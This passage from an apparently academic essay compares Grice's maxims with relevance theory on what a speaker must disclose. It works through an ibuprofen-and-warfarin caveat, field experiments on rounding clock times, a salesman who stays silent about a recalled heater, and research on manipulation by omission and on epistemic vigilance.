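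For Grice, a lie breaks a maxim of Quality, while an omission breaks the first maxim of Quantity. In relevance theory, both can fail because they lead the listener to a false conclusion. An answer recommending ibuprofen may contain only true sentences and still fail a user on warfarin who concludes that ibuprofen is safe for them.

A speaker is not responsible for every conclusion a listener might draw. After Lisa refuses supper, Alan may conclude that she would accept an invitation another time. Wilson and Sperber call this a weak implicature, because her words encourage the conclusion somewhat but don't clearly mandate it. If Alan draws it, he takes part of the responsibility himself. An answer that recommends ibuprofen can also encourage, more or less strongly, the conclusion that it is safe with the user's other tablets. The encouragement is strong if the user mentioned warfarin in the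 question. It is weaker if the user mentioned no medication, but there is probably still some, since they asked what they should take.

### What the ibuprofen answer should contain

Under the presumption of optimal relevance, a caveat belongs to the disclosure baseline if including it would have made the answer more relevant to this listener and the speaker was able and willing to include it.

The user who mentions warfarin already knows that they take a blood thinner. The caveat adds that people on blood thinners should not take ibuprofen. Together these premises imply that this user should not take it, much as the news about Bill combined with what the listener knew about Susan. The user learns this from one sentence, and it changes what they will do.

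Without the caveat, the answer may not even satisfy the first clause. The user's main conclusion from it is that ibuprofen is a suitable remedy for them, which is false and so is not a positive cognitive effect. Like the jealous husband's guess, the answer seems relevant but largely is not. This is a more serious fault than the one found under Grice's maxims, where the answer was only less informative than it should have been.

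For the pharmacist, the caveat is only more to read, so it normally falls outside the baseline, as it does under Grice's maxims. Relevance theory allows a further exception for things the listener knows but may not have in mind. Sperber and Wilson argue that people do not interpret an utterance against everything in their memory, partly because reminders could then never be relevant. A pharmacist who takes warfarin and is looking for something for their own sore back might not think of the interaction, so the caveat would be worth reading. An assistant could leave the caveat out for a pharmacist checking a dose for a textbook, but would have less reason to if the pharmacist were about to take the tablets.

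The user who has not mentioned medication is again the hardest case. Relevance depends on the person and the time, so the caveat would greatly improve the answer for a user on warfarin and slightly worsen it for one who takes no blood thinner, even if both worded their question identically.

The ability-and-preference clause does not settle whether the assistant should mention warfarin. Sperber and Wilson say that a speaker cannot be more relevant than her knowledge permits, and the assistant does not know that this user takes the drug. But it does know that some users take it without saying so, and it can write a sentence addressed to them. Whether it should depends on weighing a large benefit to a few readers against a small burden on the rest, which would require estimates of how likely and how serious the harm is. The definition of relevance to an individual contains no rule for adding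 up effects across readers.

The theory is more helpful with the wording of a caveat, where Mary's three possible answers have close parallels:

- "Some medicines are unsafe with ibuprofen" is like "meat". It is true, but it does not tell a user on warfarin that their own medicine is one of them.
- "Do not take it with a blood thinner such as warfarin" is like "chicken". It tells them what they need to know in words they are likely to recognise.
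- "NSAIDs increase the risk of haemorrhage with vitamin K antagonists" is like the answer with the sum. An expert can work out that it covers ibuprofen and warfarin, but many patients can't.

Putting the condition first, as in "If you take a blood thinner such as warfarin", would also reduce the effort for readers who don't take one, because they could stop after a few words.

The generic disclaimer "I am not a doctor" takes even less effort, but it has hardly any effect, because it does not combine with anything the user knows about their tablets.

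### Which effects are worth which effort?

The comparisons in Mary's case are easy because effect or effort is roughly the same in each pair of answers. A caveat usually adds to both, and there is no common unit for comparing them. A relevance theorist can explain an included caveat by saying that its effect outweighed the effort of reading it, and an omitted one by saying that the effort was too great. Since the theory can explain either choice after the fact, it doesn't predict which one an assistant will make. Sperber and Wilson made a very similar complaint about Grice's followers.

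The notion of a positive cognitive effect is also vague, as Sperber and Wilson concede, although they regard this as a problem for cognitive psychology in general. Dessalles (2011), in *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance*, credits them with treating relevance as a matter of cognition rather than social convention, but objects that they do not explain how the mind computes relevance.

Sperber and Wilson reply that the mind can achieve relevance without computing it, and that a theory of the mind needs only comparisons. They liken relevance to flexibility. If two objects bend equally far, the one that bends more easily is more flexible. If one bends easily but only a little, and the other bends a long way but only with force, there may be no answer as to which is more flexible, yet people still use the concept without difficulty.

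Sperber and Wilson accept that one could define a numerical measure of relevance for a machine by counting its conclusions and the steps it took to reach them, then deciding how to weigh one against the other. For a computer used for economic benefit, both could be expressed in dollars and cents. They doubt that this would work for people, because psychologists do not know the elementary steps of human thought. Time is also a poor measure of effort, since a minute of intense concentration takes more effort than a minute of daydreaming. Wilson and Sperber add that calculating numerical values would itself take effort, making whatever the person was processing less relevant. Sperber and Wilson speculate instead that the mind monitors physical changes in the brain caused by its own activity, much as people can feel how hard their muscles are working.

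They also deny that there is a single correct ratio of effort to effect. The effort someone will make for a given effect varies with how alert they are, and some people are generally more alert than others. A speaker who misjudges this may demand too much effort or provide too little effect.

This is a reasonable defence of a psychological theory. A reader can sense, without assigning a number, that a paragraph isn't worth finishing. It works less well as guidance on disclosure, because the assistant has to predict the balance of effects and effort for a reader whose alertness it cannot observe.

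Even so, the objection that relevance theory fits any outcome is too strong. Sperber and Wilson allow for rough judgements, such as "irrelevant" or "very relevant", and these are enough for some of the ibuprofen cases. When the user has mentioned warfarin, a sentence that prevents serious bleeding is worth reading under any plausible weighting of effect against effort. When a caveat has no effect, as for the pharmacist who already has the interaction in mind, it isn't worth any effort. The theory gives much less guidance about a warning of mild stomach upset, or about the user who has not mentioned any medication.

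### Two attempts at measurement

Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, use probabilities to model relevance. In their example, Peter offers Mary coffee at 6 pm, and she replies that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Before and after her reply, the model assigns a probability to each of eight propositions of the form "Mary does not want to drink X". The probability that she does not want coffee rises from 0.40 to 0.92, while the probability that she does not want fruit tea falls from 0.60 to 0.02.

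Unger and Buschmeier measure the utility of the reply by how far it changes these probabilities, using a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If *p* is the probability of a proposition before the reply and *q* is its probability afterwards, the model calculates *p* ln(*p*/*q*) − *p* + *q*, and adds up the results. For effort, it uses the number of facts in the background knowledge that an interpretation requires. They compare five interpretations:

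| Interpretation | Background knowledge | What Peter wants to know | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Various drinks | Which drinks Mary would refuse | 2.35 |
| 2 | Coffee only | Same | Infinite, because most questions have no answer |
| 3 | Various drinks, with an extra layer for hot and cold | Same | 0.74 |
| 4 | Various drinks, plus facts about health | Same | 2.35 |
| 5 | Same as 4 | Also whether Mary is health-conscious | 2.42 |

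The model first rejects any interpretation that does not meet Peter's expectations, which rules out the second. If two interpretations have the same divergence, as the first and fourth do, it keeps the one that needs fewer facts, in this case the first. It then selects the remaining interpretation with the highest divergence. The extra facts about health are worthwhile only in the fifth interpretation, where Peter has a use for them.

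This gives relevance theory a precise form, but it still doesn't specify how much extra effort a given gain in effect justifies. The model uses the number of facts only to break ties between interpretations with the same divergence, so it never trades effect against effort. An assistant that used the same rule to choose what to write would include every caveat that changed the reader's beliefs even slightly, however long the answer became.

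The divergence is also an imperfect measure of positive cognitive effect. In the first interpretation, coffee, which Peter asked about, contributes 0.19 to the total (about 8%), while fruit tea contributes 1.46 (about 62%). The divergence also doesn't depend on whether the new beliefs are true. If an answer made a user confident that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, that large change in belief would count in the answer's favour.

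Unger and Buschmeier acknowledge other limits. They had to write the candidate interpretations by hand, and they model only the listener, leaving the speaker's choice of what to say for later work. They did not test the model on people, but they suggest that experimenters could use its predictions.

Dessalles does use a common unit, the bit, and replaces effect and effort with two kinds of complexity. Generation complexity is the length of the shortest set of instructions the world would need to produce a situation, given what the observer knows about how the world works. Description complexity is the length of the shortest description that identifies the situation for the observer. A situation's unexpectedness is its generation complexity minus its description complexity, and the situation is relevant if this difference is above zero.

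Suppose a lottery draws six numbers from 49. Any draw takes about 34 bits to generate, because each number takes log₂ 49 ≈ 5.6 bits. An ordinary draw takes about as many bits to describe, so it isn't worth mentioning. But 1–2–3–4–5–6 has a very short description, so people would talk about it. Dessalles also analyses a recorded conversation in which a student tells a friend that she ran into a life-drawing model in a Chicago restaurant, about a week after drawing the model in class. He argues that details such as the size of the city and how recently it happened belong in the story because they make it more unexpected.

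Dessalles also covers replies that make a situation less unexpected, for example by explaining it. Such replies are closer to advice, but the account still measures how surprising something is rather than how useful it would be to know. In one of his examples, a 40-year-old woman unknown to the listener died last week in a distant place. The week of her death takes about 11 bits to generate, but singling her out among seven billion people takes about 33, so the unexpectedness is −22 and the news is not relevant. If she had been a neighbour or a celebrity, the news could have been relevant, because she would have been easier to describe. Her death is equally serious in each case, but seriousness does not enter the calculation. Such a measure could rank a curious fact about ibuprofen above a warning that it might cause someone to bleed.

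## Do people's answers follow truthfulness or the listener's needs?

When a stranger asks the time at 3:08, many people say "ten past three", and nobody minds the two-minute error. *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, 2002) used this habit to test whether speakers aim at strict truth or at relevance. If they aim at strict truth, rounding is at best a forgivable lapse to save effort. In relevance theory, which has no maxim of truthfulness, the rounded time may be the best answer. Most appointments and television programmes start on the hour or half hour, so someone due somewhere at 3:30 will draw the same conclusions from "3:10" as from "3:08", and the round time is supposed to be easier to process.

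### Asking strangers the time

The experimenters noted people's answers but did not look at their watches, so they could not tell whether a particular person who said "3:10" had rounded, and could only estimate how many people did. One minute in five is a multiple of five, so 20% of answers would be round even if everyone were exact. If a proportion *r* of people round, the percentage of round answers, *M*, should be 20 + 80*r*, where 20 is the percentage of people whose watches show a multiple of five and 80*r* is the percentage who round from some other time. So *r* = (*M* − 20)/80.

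| Condition | Answers counted | Multiples of five | Estimated rounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue watch | 49 | 98% | 97% |
| Digital watch | 38 | 65.8% | 57% |
| Ordinary request | 44 | 95.5% | 94% |
| Asker is setting a watch | 42 | 59.5% | 49% |
| Appointment 16 to 30 minutes away | 40 | 97.5% | 97% |
| Appointment 0 to 14 minutes away | 59 | 79.7% | 75% |

People may round the time out of laziness. Many analogue watches mark only every fifth minute, so a round time is easier to read. On a digital watch, the exact time is easier to give because rounding takes an extra step. The researchers approached male science students at the Jussieu campus in Paris, because digital watches were unpopular in France but common in this group. The students with digital watches rounded much less, so laziness probably explains some of the rounding. But 25 of the 38 still gave a multiple of five, compared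 with the eight or so expected if everyone had answered exactly.

People may also round the time out of prudence, because they don't trust their watches to the minute. In a shopping centre in Lille, an experimenter asked some people for the time in the ordinary way, and asked others while holding a watch that he said was going wrong. Everyone he asked wore an analogue watch, so both groups had the same reasons to be lazy or prudent, but an estimated 94% of the first group rounded and only 49% of the second. This shows that people respond to what the listener needs, but not that they normally round for the listener's sake. They might round to save themselves trouble until someone gives them a reason to be exact.

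In the third experiment, the experimenters did not hint that accuracy mattered. Two of them approached 142 people who had analogue watches in the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris, asked for the time and added that they had an appointment at a time such as 2:30. They worked in half-hour periods and always gave the end of the period as the appointment time, so they asked some people almost half an hour before the appointment and others only a few minutes before. The experimenters did not know the study's purpose or prediction, and had instructions to use the same manner and tone throughout.

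The researchers divided the answers into groups by how long before the appointment they fell. They excluded 26 answers that fell exactly 15 minutes before it, so that each group covered 15 possible minutes. Three of the 15 minutes in each group were multiples of five, so the 20% correction still applied. They also excluded 17 answers that were hard to assign, which left 99.

Fewer people rounded when the appointment was close (χ² = 6.64, p = .01). Only one of the 40 people in the earlier group gave a time that was not a multiple of five, compared with 12 of the 59 in the later group. The researchers call the effect relatively small, and it depends on few people. But those 12 people had apparently inferred a need that nobody had mentioned. A two-minute error at 3:08 is harmless to someone with a 3:30 appointment, but at 3:28 it may affect whether they relax for another moment or start to worry.

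Unger and Buschmeier use a passer-by asking the time to show that some questions do not reveal what conclusions the listener hopes to draw. Mentioning the appointment supplies some of this information, and a few people used it.

### Are round times easier to process?

Relevance theory explains rounding partly by the effort it saves the listener. Solt, Cummins and Palmović (2017) pointed out in *The preference for approximation* that this saving had been assumed but not verified, and tested it in two experiments.

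In a memory test, 34 German speakers saw a series of three, four or five clock times, described as train departures, and then said whether another time had been in the series. In series of three, they were right in 87.8% of trials for quarter hours, 84.7% for other multiples of five, and 79.0% for times such as 3:21. In series of five, round times lost their advantage, perhaps because participants had developed strategies by then. The number of syllables explained the results as well as roundness did, so round times may have been easier to remember only because they had fewer syllables.

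In the other experiment, 22 people judged whether proposed answers to sums such as 3:45 plus 30 minutes were correct. They were right 97.1% of the time when the starting time was a quarter hour and the interval was 30 or 45 minutes. When neither the starting time nor the interval was a multiple of five, accuracy fell to 82.8%, and correct responses took 1.4 seconds on average, up from 0.8. Quarter hours were also easier than other multiples of five, which suggests that brevity is not the whole explanation.

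Rounding can also help people remember numbers other than clock times. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* reports an experiment in which people read articles with either precise or rounded numbers. Those who saw rounded numbers were over 20 percentage points more likely to recall numbers close to the precise values. A less accurate statement can therefore leave someone with a more accurate belief, which supports Wilson and Sperber's view that listeners need truth in the conclusions they draw rather than in the literal words.

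### Later studies of telling the time

Gibbs and Bryant (2008), in *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions*, ran four experiments on how people answer questions about the time in real life. They too concluded that speakers try to be optimally relevant, and that a rounded answer is often enough for this. Solt and colleagues cite this study and a Japanese one by Hayashi (2005) as having findings similar to those of the French experiments.

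Gibbs and Bryant also studied the rest of the reply, including words such as "almost", hesitations such as "um", and pauses. They argue that these help the listener, for example by letting him infer that a rounded answer is adequate. This is harder to establish than rounding itself, because a person may say "um" while taking a moment to read a watch. The listener could learn something from the hesitation even if the speaker did not intend it to help him.

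More recently, Mühlenbernd and Solt (2022), in *Modeling (im)precision in context*, asked participants to report the time of an event in two different situations. They could reproduce the answers with a model in which speakers balance being informative, being accurate and keeping the answer simple for the hearer. Van der Henst and colleagues had claimed that helpful speakers care about accuracy only as far as relevance requires it. Giving accuracy its own weight suggests a less radical possibility, that speakers value accuracy for its own sake but will give up some of it for the other two goals. But the model's success does not show that this separate weight is necessary.

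Speakers may also care how they sound. *Context, precision, and social perception* found that using a precise form such as "forty-nine minutes" instead of "about fifty minutes" affects how people judge a speaker's status and solidarity. Some of the students with digital watches may have rounded to avoid sounding pedantic, or out of habit.

### Can the experiments decide between relevance theory and Grice?

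The results count against a norm of strict accuracy. If people felt they had to give the time as exactly as they knew it, nearly all the students with digital watches would have read out the display.

But Grice's first maxim of Quantity also ties informativeness to the purpose of the exchange. A man setting his watch needs the exact minute, and so may someone with an appointment in two minutes. Grice's account, like relevance theory, therefore predicts less rounding in both cases. His second maxim of Quantity, which discourages unnecessary detail, can also explain why people round at other times.

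The remaining difficulty for Grice is that "ten past three" is strictly false at 3:08, so it seems to break a maxim of Quality. A defender could reply that the speaker never claimed accuracy to the minute. Solt and colleagues describe a proposal by the linguist Manfred Krifka that people report measurements on scales of different fineness. At 2:41, a speaker would say "2:41" on a scale of single minutes, "2:40" on a five-minute scale and "2:45" on a scale of quarter hours. For a speaker using the five-minute scale, "2:40" is correct. Wilson and Sperber object that no single standard of precision suits every case, but a Gricean can reply that the scale depends on the purpose of the exchange.

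Theories other than relevance theory can also take processing effort into account. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) presents a Gricean model of the word "around" and considers a teacher who knows that 19 children came to class but says "around 20". The model could accommodate such answers by giving round numbers a smaller penalty. Solt and colleagues note that other theories could incorporate their findings about effort.

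Van der Henst and Sperber (2004), in *Testing the cognitive and the communicative principles of relevance*, accept that a result gives a theory only weak support if other theories are equally compatible with it. They also concede that the people who rounded the time for the man setting his watch may still have been optimally relevant. These people may have doubted their watches or been reluctant to work out the exact minute, and the ability-and-preference clause allows for both. Either a round or an exact answer from any one person is therefore consistent with the theory. The experiments test only its prediction that exact answers become more common as accuracy becomes more useful to the listener.

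A stronger test would vary the listener's effort as well as the benefit, which the watch experiments did not do. Comparing analogue with digital watches changes the speaker's effort, but the listener hears the same kinds of answer in both cases.

Van der Henst and Sperber describe a reasoning experiment that did vary both effect and effort. Participants saw four cards showing 6, 4, E and A, and had to decide which to turn over to check the claim that every card with a 6 on its front has an E on its back. The correct choice is the 6 and the A, since only a 6 without an E would disprove the claim. Some participants read that a machine had been printing cards with a 6 but no E, and that the person in charge said he had fixed it, so they had a reason to look for that misprint. For some, the machine printed only two numbers and two letters, so the misprint was a 6 with an A, which was easier to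 imagine. Each change made correct choices more common, and combining them worked best. This is better evidence that effect and effort both matter, but it concerns how people interpret a claim, not what they choose to tell someone.

### From the time of day to a warning

The watch experiments concern precision, and omitting a warning differs from rounding a number. Someone who hears "3:10" instead of "3:08" still learns roughly what time it is, but a user on warfarin who gets a recommendation of ibuprofen without the caveat learns nothing about the danger. The experimenters also did not vary how much harm a poor answer could do. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) identifies a related gap in research on alerts from AI systems, namely whether people whose attention is already taken up can still work out what a brief alert leaves unsaid.

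The person who mentions an appointment still resembles the user who asks about ibuprofen and mentions warfarin, because both volunteer a fact that makes a further detail important without asking for it. The person who only asks the time is more like the user who mentions no other medication. Nearly everyone with an analogue watch gave this person a rounded time, which suits most people who ask.

Rounding the time does not suit everyone. Van der Henst and Sperber imagine a passenger whose train leaves at 4:29. If he hears "4:30" when it is really 4:28, he may think he has missed a train he could still catch. Giving an answer that works in the usual case may be reasonable when a stranger is doing someone a small favour and the worst likely result is a missed train. The experiments give no reason to think it would be reasonable when someone the answer doesn't suit could suffer serious bleeding.

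These results also don't establish what speakers ought to do. About half of people rounded the time for the man setting his watch, but he may still have been entitled to the exact minute.

But what speakers usually do affects what a listener can safely infer. Someone with an appointment at 2:30 hears "half past two" and reasons that if it were 2:28, the speaker would have said so. That inference is unsafe, because about three-quarters of people in the Luxembourg Gardens rounded when the appointment was this close. Telling the speaker why the exact minute matters would be safer, but in Lille only about half of the people who were told gave an exact answer.

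## May a speaker leave something out because it prefers to?

Speakers sometimes know something the listener would want to hear but would rather not say it. For Grice, a speaker who is unwilling to give what the exchange requires breaks the Cooperative Principle, unless he opts out openly. In relevance theory, a speaker promises only the most relevant utterance he is able and willing to produce. If his unwillingness limits what he promises, he could apparently leave out almost anything he preferred not to say.

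### How the preference clause came about

Sperber and Wilson already accepted in 1986 that a speaker may withhold information. They argued that speaker and listener both want to save the listener effort, but that the listener wants the most relevant information the speaker has, and the speaker may have reasons to keep it to herself. That is why, under the second clause of the presumption, the speaker originally promised only the easiest wording.

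On this view, the only purpose a speaker and listener must share is that the listener should understand what the speaker means. The speaker can achieve this while saying less than Grice's first maxim of Quantity requires. Sperber and Wilson accept that people who hold back what we would like to know are "no doubt much to blame", but not for violating a principle of communication.

By 1995 they thought the second clause required too much of speakers in one way and too little in another. It required too much because a speaker may be too lazy to look for the wording that is easiest to understand, or may avoid it because it is rude. Listeners know this and make allowances, so the revised clause mentions the speaker's preferences.

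It demanded too little because it gave listeners no reason to expect more than the minimum of information. Suppose Henry asks Mary, "Do all, or at least some, of your neighbours have pets?" and she answers, "Some of them do." Most people would take her to mean that not all of them do. Under the 1986 version, Henry should have stopped at "at least some", provided that this was worth knowing. Under the revised version, he can also expect Mary to say "all of them" if that is true and she is able and willing to say it. As she doesn't, he has three possible explanations:

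1. She is unwilling to tell him.
2. She does not know whether all of them have pets.
3. She knows that some of them don't.

If nothing suggests the first two, he settles on the third.

The same words don't imply this when the extra information wouldn't matter. In another of Sperber and Wilson's examples, Henry tells Mary not to use a pesticide if she or some of her neighbours have pets, and she replies that some of the neighbours certainly do. He has no reason to wonder whether all of them do, because some are enough to rule out the pesticide.

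### Unable or unwilling

Wilson and Sperber apply the same reasoning to someone who doesn't answer a question at all. If the person is clearly willing to answer, you conclude that they can't, and if they are clearly able to, you conclude that they don't want to. Sometimes you merely notice the silence, but if the person stays silent openly so that you will draw the conclusion, they communicate that they can't or won't answer.

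A vague answer works in much the same way. Sperber and Wilson adapt Grice's example of the holiday in France, with Peter asking Mary where their old acquaintance Gerard lives. She replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." What Peter can infer depends on what is out in the open between them:

| What is obvious to both | What Peter can infer |
|---|---|
| Mary wants to help plan the visit | She doesn't know exactly where Gerard lives |
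| Mary knows exactly where Gerard lives | She doesn't want to say |
| Mary is against the visit, and may or may not know | Neither of these |

The second case is hard for Grice to explain, because his implicatures depend on the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. Someone who could say where Gerard lives but refuses to is not cooperating, so she shouldn't be able to implicate anything, even her own reluctance. Wilson and Sperber object that a Gricean always has to attribute missing information to the speaker's inability to provide it. Sperber and Wilson admit that the 1986 version of their theory had trouble with this case too, because if "the South of France" was worth knowing by itself, Peter had no reason to look for a further message.

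The claim that a Gricean can appeal only to inability is too strong. A Gricean could reply that Mary has partly opted out. Sperber and Wilson expect this reply in the third case, and it seems to work in the second as well. Grice's account also allows for a speaker who says "my lips are sealed" and so reveals that she is unwilling to talk. In his example of a tutor whose reference leaves out the pupil's ability at philosophy, the reader assumes that the tutor is cooperating on the whole but is reluctant to write something down.

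The tutor still conveys his opinion, however, while Mary never gives the address. To call her cooperative, a Gricean would have to say that she and Peter share some smaller purpose, such as his understanding what she says, which is the only shared purpose relevance theory requires. This defence keeps the Cooperative Principle but removes much of what distinguished it from relevance theory.

### The recalled heater

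A parent asks a salesman whether a heater is suitable for a child's bedroom. The salesman knows that the manufacturer has recalled the model because it can catch fire, but his manager has told him not to mention recalls. He says, "It's very quiet, and the casing stays cool enough to touch." Both statements are true, and the parent buys the heater.

On Grice's account, the salesman has quietly broken the first maxim of Quantity. He and the parent accept that they are discussing whether the heater suits a child's room, and the risk of fire matters more to that question than the noise. The manager's instruction explains why he left out the risk, but it doesn't make his answer cooperative.

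The salesman has a possible defence in relevance theory. Sperber and Wilson let a speaker take prudential preferences into account, and wanting to keep his job is one. He was unwilling to mention the recall, so the noise and the casing may have been the most relevant things he had left to say. If so, his answer satisfied the ability-and-preference clause.

But that clause is only the second half of the presumption. The first half, that the utterance is worth the listener's effort, makes no exception for the speaker's preferences. So the salesman's preferences can excuse him for not being more relevant, but not for giving an answer that only seems relevant. His answer fails the first half because the parent's main conclusion, that the heater is suitable, is false. The ibuprofen answer without the caveat fails for the same reason.

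This argument applies only when the omission makes the listener's main conclusion false. Suppose instead that the heater is safe, but the salesman knows it will be half price on Monday. The parent rightly concludes that it suits the room, so the answer was worth hearing. She would have liked to know about the sale, but he preferred not to tell her, and here the clause does seem to permit the omission.

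The two omissions also differ in what the parent can work out. Most customers know that a shop would rather sell a heater today at full price, so the parent can't infer from the salesman's silence that the price won't fall. If she cares about the price, she can ask. But she doesn't know about the instruction on recalls. She can explain his silence about them in the same three ways as Henry: the salesman is unwilling to mention a recall, he doesn't know of one, or there hasn't been one. Because he seems helpful and knows the product, she concludes that there hasn't been one.

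A listener who recognises a speaker's preference for leaving something out knows not to rely on the speaker's silence, but if the preference is hidden, she concludes that there was nothing to report. Sperber and Wilson describe this default in another example, in which Mary tells Peter only that she has won a prize in the lottery. Peter has no reason to think she is holding anything back, so he assumes the prize is just big enough to be worth mentioning. If she had won a fortune and wanted to keep it quiet, he would reach the same conclusion by equally good reasoning, but it would be wrong.

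How much a speaker is expected to disclose should therefore depend on how willing he appears to be to share information, given what the listener can reasonably be expected to know, rather than on how willing he actually is. Otherwise a speaker could secretly lower the standard, and listeners could never rely on it. The salesman's answer may be as relevant as his abilities and preferences allow, which is all that relevance theory's clause requires, and still mislead the parent by leaving something out.

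The salesman can be held to this conclusion even if he never meant to convey it. Sperber and Wilson accept that this can happen even to an honest speaker. In a further version of the holiday example, Mary has told Peter that she is in touch with Gerard, but now says she doesn't know exactly where he lives. Unless she explains, Peter may justifiably take her to be admitting that she misinformed him earlier, though she didn't intend to admit that. If Mary can be committed to a conclusion she didn't foresee, the salesman can hardly disown one he could easily foresee.

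The salesman might later protest that he never said anything about recalls. Bonalumi and colleagues studied similar denials in two experiments, reported in the collection *Relevance in mind* (Wharton, Maillat and colleagues, 2024). The speakers' incentives to mislead affected how responsible participants held them for what their audience had understood, but later denials did not. Participants were quite ready to reinterpret the original remark once they learned that what the audience had understood was false, even when they knew the speaker had an incentive to deceive. A denial may therefore change what people think the salesman meant without reducing his responsibility for what the parent believed.

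The salesman could have avoided the problem by saying, "I can't discuss recalls, so please check with the manufacturer." In Grice's terms, this is opting out. In relevance theory, it lets the parent recognise the preference, so she no longer takes silence as good news. He should say the same sentence under both theories, but for different reasons. The manager is unlikely to approve it, because the instruction helps sell recalled heaters only while customers don't know about the instruction.

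### Keeping a thought from coming to mind

Relevance theory can also explain how the salesman's true remarks help to hide the recall. Maillat and Oswald's *Defining Manipulative Discourse* (2009) starts from the listener's habit of interpreting an utterance only until it seems relevant enough. A manipulator makes some background assumptions so prominent that the listener stops before reaching the one that would have made him object.

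*Constraining context*, a later chapter by Maillat and Oswald, distinguishes two ways of doing this. A speaker can make the favourable assumptions easier to think of, which reduces the listener's effort, or make them more convincing, for example by repeating them or having an expert state them.

Maillat and Oswald's main experimental evidence is a trick question: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" In a 1981 experiment, up to two-thirds of people answered "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Maillat and Oswald suggest that people think of Moses only as a figure from the Bible because they are busy answering the question. The experiment shows how easily people overlook something when their attention is on a task, but not how often speakers take advantage of that.

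Maillat and Oswald's political example is weaker evidence. They argue that the US government led the public to think about war with Iraq in the context of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and so kept other considerations out of mind. By the time of the invasion, about half of Americans believed that Saddam Hussein had some connection with the attacks. Maillat and Oswald take this as a sign that the strategy worked, but a survey of people's beliefs can't show what caused them.

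The account fits the ibuprofen answer fairly well. A user on warfarin knows they take it, even if they haven't mentioned it. But the instructions about food and the gap between doses direct their attention to their stomach and the timing, and may suggest that the assistant has already dealt with safety. The user then has little reason to think about their other tablets. A caveat naming warfarin would have reminded them of those tablets and explained why they matter.

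It fits the heater less neatly, because the parent has never heard of the recall and so the salesman isn't keeping her from remembering it. At most he keeps her from wondering whether something might be wrong with the heater. Oswald's definition of successful deception, in *It Is Easy to Miss Something You Are Not Looking For*, may cover this. On that definition, the listener accepts what the speaker says, and the speaker has kept him from thinking of critical information that would have made him question it. Oswald adds that the information must exist and that it "could be accessible to him".

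The heater case meets this condition if "accessible" includes what the parent could find on the manufacturer's website. If the manufacturer had told only its retailers about the fault, the case might not meet it, but the salesman's silence would mislead the parent just as much. Misleading by omission is therefore broader than deception in Oswald's sense, because it includes withholding facts that only the speaker could have supplied.

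A speaker can manipulate someone without a selfish motive. Maillat and Oswald imagine a seriously ill man who is terrified of needles. His friend persuades him to go to hospital for a new treatment without telling him that it involves injections. They count this as manipulation, even though the friend wants him to get better and the treatment may help. By the same reasoning, leaving out the warfarin caveat to avoid frightening a user would also be manipulation.

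They also allow for second-hand manipulation, as when a cult's follower sincerely repeats its founder's misleading message. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption elsewhere in the article that manipulation involves an intention to deceive, but such manipulation does happen. Suppose a new salesman who knows nothing of the recall recommends the heater in words his manager wrote. The parent ends up with the same false belief. The salesman hasn't misled her by omission, because he didn't know what he was leaving out, but the manager has used him to mislead her.

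### The listener's defence

In 2010 Sperber and several colleagues, including Wilson, gave the name epistemic vigilance to people's ability to guard against misinformation from others. Relevance theory already allowed for this, since Wilson and Sperber note that a listener can recognise what a speaker wants him to believe without believing it. They presume that young children simply expect speakers to be relevant, whereas competent adults know that a speaker may be mistaken or may only want to seem relevant. Adults may still expect real relevance by default.

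Oswald lists what a deceiver must keep from the listener's mind, and the same list can tell a vigilant listener what to look for:

- contradictions within the message
- conflicts between the message and what the listener already believes
- new information that would undermine the message
- reasons to doubt the speaker's goodwill or competence

The first two checks would catch many lies but are little help against an omission. The salesman's remarks are true and consistent with each other, and nothing the parent knows about heaters conflicts with them. The third check would require her to look for information she has no reason to think exists. She is left to judge the salesman's goodwill. She knows that shops want to sell things, so she may discount his praise of the heater. But she can't infer from this general motive that he has orders to keep quiet about recalls.

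General suspicion doesn't help much. Maillat and Oswald cite an experiment in which people missed anomalies in a text even after being warned that it contained some. They add that a more precise warning might have worked better. A parent who refused to draw any conclusion from a salesman's silence would have to check every possible danger herself, and would gain little from asking him.

She can best protect herself by asking a specific question. If she asks whether the manufacturer has recalled the heater, the salesman has to tell her, openly refuse, or lie. But she has to think of recalls first, just as a user has to know that medicines can interact before asking whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin.

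Users of an AI assistant may find it even harder to judge whether something is missing. The company that provides the assistant can instruct it to keep its answers short or avoid certain subjects, and users usually can't read those instructions. A user on warfarin who doesn't know the assistant was told to be brief may take the lack of a warning to mean that ibuprofen is safe to take with their tablets.

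## Do listeners' expectations create duties, and can an AI system have them?

The word "expect" can express a prediction or a demand. Someone who expects rain has no grounds for complaint if it stays dry, but someone who expects a friend to repay a loan thinks the friend ought to. A user who expects an AI assistant to mention a serious danger may be predicting the warning or demanding it. Grice's theory and relevance theory explain why the user makes the prediction, and the disclosure baseline depends on whether that prediction is reasonable. Neither the theories nor the baseline settles whether anyone owes the user the warning.

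Suppose a man always tells his neighbour when roadworks are about to close their street. After a few years she can reasonably infer from his silence that the street is open, but it isn't obvious that he now has a duty to keep her informed. People can also be owed more than they expect. Sperber and Wilson observe that a servant addressing his master must make quite sure that he has something relevant to say, while the master may say whatever he wishes. That may be an accurate description of such households, but the master still has no excuse for failing to warn his servant about a rotten stair.

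### Why should anyone follow the maxims?

Grice asked why we assume that people will follow the maxims, a question he considered fundamental. One answer, which he called dull but adequate at a certain level, is that people do follow them. They learn the habit as children, and breaking it would take effort, just as inventing lies takes more effort than telling the truth. This answer explains why we expect people to follow the maxims, but Grice also wanted to show that the practice is reasonable and that people should not abandon it.

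For a time he was attracted to the idea that a conversation resembles a contract. In his example, a driver is struggling with a stranded car and someone passes by. The driver may have some hope of help. Once the passer-by joins him in tinkering under the bonnet, he expects more, and his expectations become more specific. Grice thought that conversations typically share three features with this kind of joint work:

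- The participants have an immediate aim in common, though their ultimate aims may conflict. Each may want to mend the car so that he can drive off and leave the other stranded.
- What each of them contributes depends on what the other does.
- They understand, usually without saying so, that neither will just walk away before both are content to stop.

Even a chat over the garden wall has a common aim, which is that each person should for the moment share the other's interests.

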